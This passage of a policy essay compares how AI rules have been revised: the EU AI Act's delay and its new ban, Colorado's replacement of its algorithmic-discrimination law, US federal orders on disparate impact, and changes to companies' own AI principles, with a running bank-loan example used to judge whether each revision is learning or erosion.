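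Vera Lúcia Raposo goes further in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Verfassungsblog, 2026), arguing that the Act's real problems lie in its design and that the new dates give everyone "more time to remain uncertain". Her best example is the standards, which are supposed to suit fields as different as healthcare, policing and education. A standard that works in one field may mean little in another. If the standard for bias eventually requires companies to use measures "appropriate to the context", the bank will have no more guidance than it had when its directors told the staff to be fair.

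AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, a joint analysis by several campaign groups, objects to the change for nearly the opposite reason. Raposo thinks the Act's requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding, while these groups think the EU has weakened protections that people never had a chance to use. They complain that there was no proper impact assessment, and warn that powerful companies will learn to treat the period before a law applies as a second chance to weaken it. An article on Jean-Monnet-Saar, an academic website on European law, also criticises how the Commission collected particular complaints from stakeholders at workshops and turned them into technical amendments that even specialists find hard to follow. Stan (2026), in *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*, reports that industry still found the wider deregulation drive too slow.

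The regulation did solve some problems. Extending the permission to use sensitive data fixed a real gap, and Raposo herself praises the new ban. But her objection holds for the delay. The preamble says the Commission should have the standards and guidance ready in time, but nothing happens automatically if it doesn't. If the standards are late again in 2027, legislators will have to choose between applying the duties without them and postponing the duties a second time.

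The AI Act already had a procedure for revising its list of banned practices, because *Article 112* requires the European Commission to review the list every year. The Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) describes the first review. When officials consulted the member states in spring 2025, most of those present saw no need for changes, mainly because the bans had applied for only a few months and there was little evidence about them.

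A scandal then broke out over sexualised images made with Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI. The new ban followed that scandal, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. Negotiators agreed on the ban on 7 May 2026, and the Commission published its first annual review on 20 May.

Legislators did ignore the review procedure, as AlgorithmWatch and its partners object, but the review could only have led to a proposal, because changing the bans takes new legislation. Ignoring it mostly meant losing evidence and consultation. The episode also shows a weakness in annual reviews, since the member states' answer was reasonable when they gave it but out of date within a year.

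### Colorado's first law and its replacement

Colorado's legislature went further than the EU and replaced its law before the main duties had applied. In May 2024 Governor Jared Polis signed Senate Bill 24-205, the first broad American state law on discrimination by AI. It would have required companies that built or used AI for important decisions, including those on loans, to use reasonable care to protect people from "algorithmic discrimination". The term covered unlawful disparate impact as well as deliberate discrimination.

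In his signing letter, Polis noted that the law regulated results regardless of intent, and he urged the legislature to reconsider this before the law took effect in February 2026. Legislators could not agree on how to change the law, and in August 2025 they postponed its effective date to 30 June 2026. In April 2026, xAI challenged the law in court.

According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), a senator introduced the replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, on 1 May and the governor signed it on 14 May. It passed the Senate by 34 votes to 1 and the House by 57 to 6. Robert Rodriguez, who had sponsored the first law in the Senate, also sponsored the second. Since the new law repeals the provisions that xAI had challenged, the company probably has little left to argue about.

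The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. Put next to the first law, it looks like this:

| | Senate Bill 24-205 (2024) | Senate Bill 26-189 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty | Reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination | No such duty, though existing discrimination law still applies |
| Systems covered | Those whose output could alter an important decision | Those whose output does affect the outcome and is more than a trivial factor |
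| Looking for discrimination | Yearly impact assessments and reviews, and a report to the attorney general if a company finds any | Nothing required |
| What the supplier must tell the user | Includes how it tested for discrimination | Intended and harmful uses, kinds of training data, known limits, and instructions for monitoring and human review |
| Notice before the decision | Yes | Yes, and a prominent public notice is enough |
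| Explanation of a bad outcome | The principal reasons, the system's role, and the type and source of the data | The system's role, within 30 days, and details of the system and data on request |
| Correcting data | Yes | Yes, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, "to the extent commercially reasonable" |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only, usually after 60 days in which the company can put things right |
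| Sharing the blame | Not addressed | By relative fault, and a contract generally cannot shift liability for a company's own discrimination |

Suppose the woman the bank refused lives in Colorado. Under either law, she can have her record corrected if it includes someone else's missed payment. The first law would also have entitled her to the main reasons for the refusal. The second law omits that right, but she loses little because federal law already requires lenders to give reasons.

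The new law weakens her right to human review in one way and strengthens it in another. "Commercially reasonable" gives the bank more room to refuse than "technically feasible" did, because a bank can nearly always find someone to look at a file but may say that it costs too much. However, the new law also defines human review. The reviewer must have the training and authority to change the decision, must consider the available evidence, and must not simply default to the system's output. A loan officer with two minutes for each file is unlikely to meet these requirements.

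Creditworthy people in group A lose more. Under the first law, the bank would have had to assess its model every year and report any unlawful disparity it found to the attorney general. Under the second, it can use the model for years without comparing refusals between groups. An applicant can still sue under existing discrimination law, but she must first suspect a pattern that nobody is required to measure.

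The change is defensible because no one could be sure what would satisfy the "reasonable care" standard. Notice, correction and review are more definite, and people can support them whatever they think about disparate impact, which may be why the votes were so one-sided. The bank's analysts and the consumer group reached a similar agreement by keeping the actions both could accept and leaving out the one they disputed. But they also kept the duty to count wrongful refusals in each group, while Colorado kept no similar duty.

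The act leaves much unspecified. It orders the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by 1 January 2027, the day its duties begin. The rulemaking therefore fell mainly in the autumn of 2026, and had to include written comments and at least one public hearing. The attorney general may also clarify when a system "materially influences" a decision, which determines whether the law covers that system. New York's audit law had problems with a similar definition. A company that waits for the final rules before designing its letters to applicants could have very little time. Phil Weiser, the attorney general responsible for the rules, leaves office in January 2027, so his successor will enforce them.

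### What "unbiased" means in Washington

Federal policy changed more sharply over the same period, without a new statute. In April 2025 President Donald Trump ordered agencies to stop relying on disparate impact as far as the law allows. The order argues that this kind of liability treats almost any difference in outcomes as evidence of discrimination, and so pushes employers and lenders to consider race to protect themselves. In November 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates consumer lending, proposed to remove disparate impact from its rules on equal credit. The Justice Department removed it from its rules for federally funded programmes the following month.

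Civil rights groups reply that a practice can shut people out unintentionally, and that intent is especially hard to prove when a model makes the decision. They add that Congress wrote disparate impact into employment law in 1991, which an executive order cannot undo. Both sides describe a real risk. Wrongful refusals in group A could stay hidden if nobody is allowed to complain about results, and a bank that fears any gap might close it by refusing more people in group B who are creditworthy.

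Another order, issued in July 2025, tells federal agencies to buy only "unbiased" language models, meaning ones that are truthful and ideologically neutral. It names diversity, equity and inclusion as an ideology that can distort a model's answers, and its examples include a model that changed the race or sex of historical figures in pictures. Critics say the government is imposing its own view of neutrality on companies that want its contracts. The government still uses the word "unbiased" after the change of administration, but it now requires something very different of suppliers. A civil rights lawyer and an official applying this order could both demand an unbiased model and disagree about nearly every test for bias.

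A third order, in December 2025, set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, on the grounds that fifty different sets of rules would burden companies and hold back American AI. The order criticised Colorado's first law by name as one that might force models to produce false results to avoid differences between groups. Opponents say that states should be free to act while Congress does not. In July 2025, the Senate had voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws.

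The loan example, in which a calibrated model refused 20% of group A and 10% of group B, helps to test that claim. If a law prohibited the gap itself, the bank could comply by reporting false scores, but it could also keep the true scores and use a different cut-off for each group. Colorado's law covered only unlawful differences, and a justified difference in impact is generally lawful. The claim is therefore weak as a description of the law, but more plausible as a prediction that cautious companies might have altered their models to avoid legal risk.

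It is hard to say how much the federal pressure contributed to Colorado's decision. The legislature acted five months after the order and within weeks of the lawsuit, but the governor had asked for much the same change in 2024.

### Texts that companies write for themselves

A company can revise its principles without a vote. Google's 2018 AI principles had separate headings for avoiding unfair bias, being accountable to people and building in privacy. They also listed uses that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. In February 2025 Google replaced them with a shorter text that mentions bias and privacy briefly and has no such list. Its executives pointed to global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead it, which is unrelated to whether the old commitments had worked.

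Changes in emphasis are harder to notice. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI*, a study from January 2026, analyses how OpenAI's public documents have used words such as "ethics", "safety" and "alignment" over time. It finds that the documents mostly discuss safety and risk, and use little of the vocabulary that academics and campaigners use for ethics. Someone who searched them for "fairness" might find little, but that would not show that OpenAI's models have become less fair, because a company can discuss bias as a safety problem.

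The documents developers write to shape their models' behaviour are more open about revision. Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, says the company expects to change it and that parts may turn out to be badly wrong. OpenAI publishes dated versions of its Model Spec, so readers can compare them, and has changed some passages after asking the public for their views. These habits are useful, but a promise to revise when understanding improves sets no date and gives nobody outside the company a right to object. A bank whose chat assistant depends on such a model would be safer if its contract included the version of the document it relied on and required the supplier to give notice before changing it.

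### Four ways to plan for revision

A fixed review date is the simplest way to plan for revision. Besides the annual reviews, the AI Act requires a report on the whole Act by August 2029 and every four years after that, and a separate assessment of enforcement by August 2031. Such dates stop people from forgetting to review the law. But they work badly when the review comes before there is any evidence, as in spring 2025, or after a scandal has forced a decision.

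Legislators can also delegate the details. The EU left them to standards bodies and Colorado to its attorney general. Specialists can update a technical standard faster than a parliament can amend a law, but the law may then depend on a document that has not been written. Colorado handled this better by putting the basic duties, including the 30-day limit for explanations, in the act itself, so they can begin even if the rules are late or incomplete. The legislature could do this because it had chosen duties that are fairly easy to state. A complete test for algorithmic discrimination would have been much harder to write into a statute.

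Trial schemes produce the evidence that a review needs. The AI Act provides for regulatory sandboxes, where companies can develop and test systems under a regulator's supervision. The European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* notes that each member state must have one running by August 2027, a year later than first planned. Raposo doubts that many companies will volunteer. On Verfassungsblog, she notes that a company that follows its agreed plan in good faith is safe from fines but remains liable for any harm it causes. That arrangement seems right for a bank, because applicants in a trial need a remedy as much as anyone else.

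Colorado's 60-day period for fixing violations is also a kind of trial run, since it expires at the start of 2030. Each January from 2028, the attorney general must report how many cases the office brought, how many companies got a chance to fix violations, and how many failed to do so. The same clause ends both the 60-day period and the reports, so the legislature should get only two reports before it has to decide whether to renew the arrangement.

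The remaining option is to state in advance what will trigger a change. The Commission's original proposal did this by having the AI Act's duties start after the standards were ready. Parliament was right to be concerned about certainty, because a company cannot plan around an announcement that might come in any month. The Commission would also have been judging its own progress. A trigger works best when it is a number or an event that outsiders can check, and when the law specifies what happens if it is never met.

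A legislator who wanted lenders to measure fairness could combine these devices:

> From 2 December 2027, every lender that uses a model must count wrongful refusals in each group once a year and send the regulator the figures. The lender must follow the official standard for counting if one exists, and otherwise explain its method. The regulator must review this duty after three years, or within six months if the gap between groups exceeds five percentage points at a quarter of lenders. Any government that proposes to delay or end the duty must first publish the figures collected so far.

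A later parliament could repeal all of this, including the last sentence, but it would have to do so openly. A government that wanted to drop the duty would have to explain why it had not published the figures.

### Learning or erosion

People tend to call a revision a retreat if they lose from it and a simplification if they gain. Four signs can help an outsider judge which it is.

- **Evidence.** The reasons refer to something people found out, either by applying the rule or from an event they had not foreseen.
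- **Protection.** The people whom the rule was meant to protect can still get what it promised, perhaps in another way.
- **Procedure.** The change followed steps that people knew beforehand, and those affected had time to respond.
- **A later check.** Somebody will collect the information that would show whether the change was a mistake.

None of these is decisive by itself. A legislature can follow its procedure perfectly and still abandon a principle, and the EU adopted its new ban by an unusual route, yet the ban is hard to object to.

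| | EU delay | New EU ban | Colorado's replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | About missing standards and authorities, not about the duties themselves | A scandal that existing rules had not prevented | Almost none from use, since the first law's main duties never applied |
| Protection | Postponed, and possibly lost for models whose design does not change | Extended | Mostly kept for individual errors, reduced for group discrimination |
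| Procedure | Ordinary legislation, on a rushed timetable according to critics | The same, outside the annual review | Ordinary legislation, in two weeks after two years of dispute |
| Later check | Reviews in 2028 and 2029 | Annual reviews | Two reports on enforcement |

The ban is an example of learning, but the delay is harder to classify as learning or erosion. When Parliament debated it, Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the text through, said the aim was "legal certainty by extending certain timelines while preserving the AI Act's architecture", according to the European Parliament's press release. His colleague Arba Kokalari said they were "pressing the pause button" and cutting red tape. McNamara's description will prove fair if the duties begin in December 2027 with working authorities to enforce them. A second postponement for the same reasons would be much stronger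 evidence of erosion, because governments would have had about two years' warning that the authorities were missing. The softer duty on staff knowledge already looks more like erosion, because legislators cited evidence about the burden on small companies but relaxed the duty for large banks as well.

Whether Colorado's second law improves on its first depends on the principle. It specifies accountability better in some ways, since it defines a real human review and stops suppliers and lenders from using contracts to escape liability for their own discrimination. It weakens transparency by dropping the statement of reasons, which matters less for loans than for jobs or housing, where other laws may not require one. It also seems to weaken fairness. The legislature removed the duty to look for discrimination before anyone had tried to comply with it, so nobody knows whether the duty would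 have been too vague, too expensive or manageable. The attorney general's two reports are unlikely to settle this, because they will include the numbers of notices and lawsuits but not the number of creditworthy people whom lenders refused in each group.
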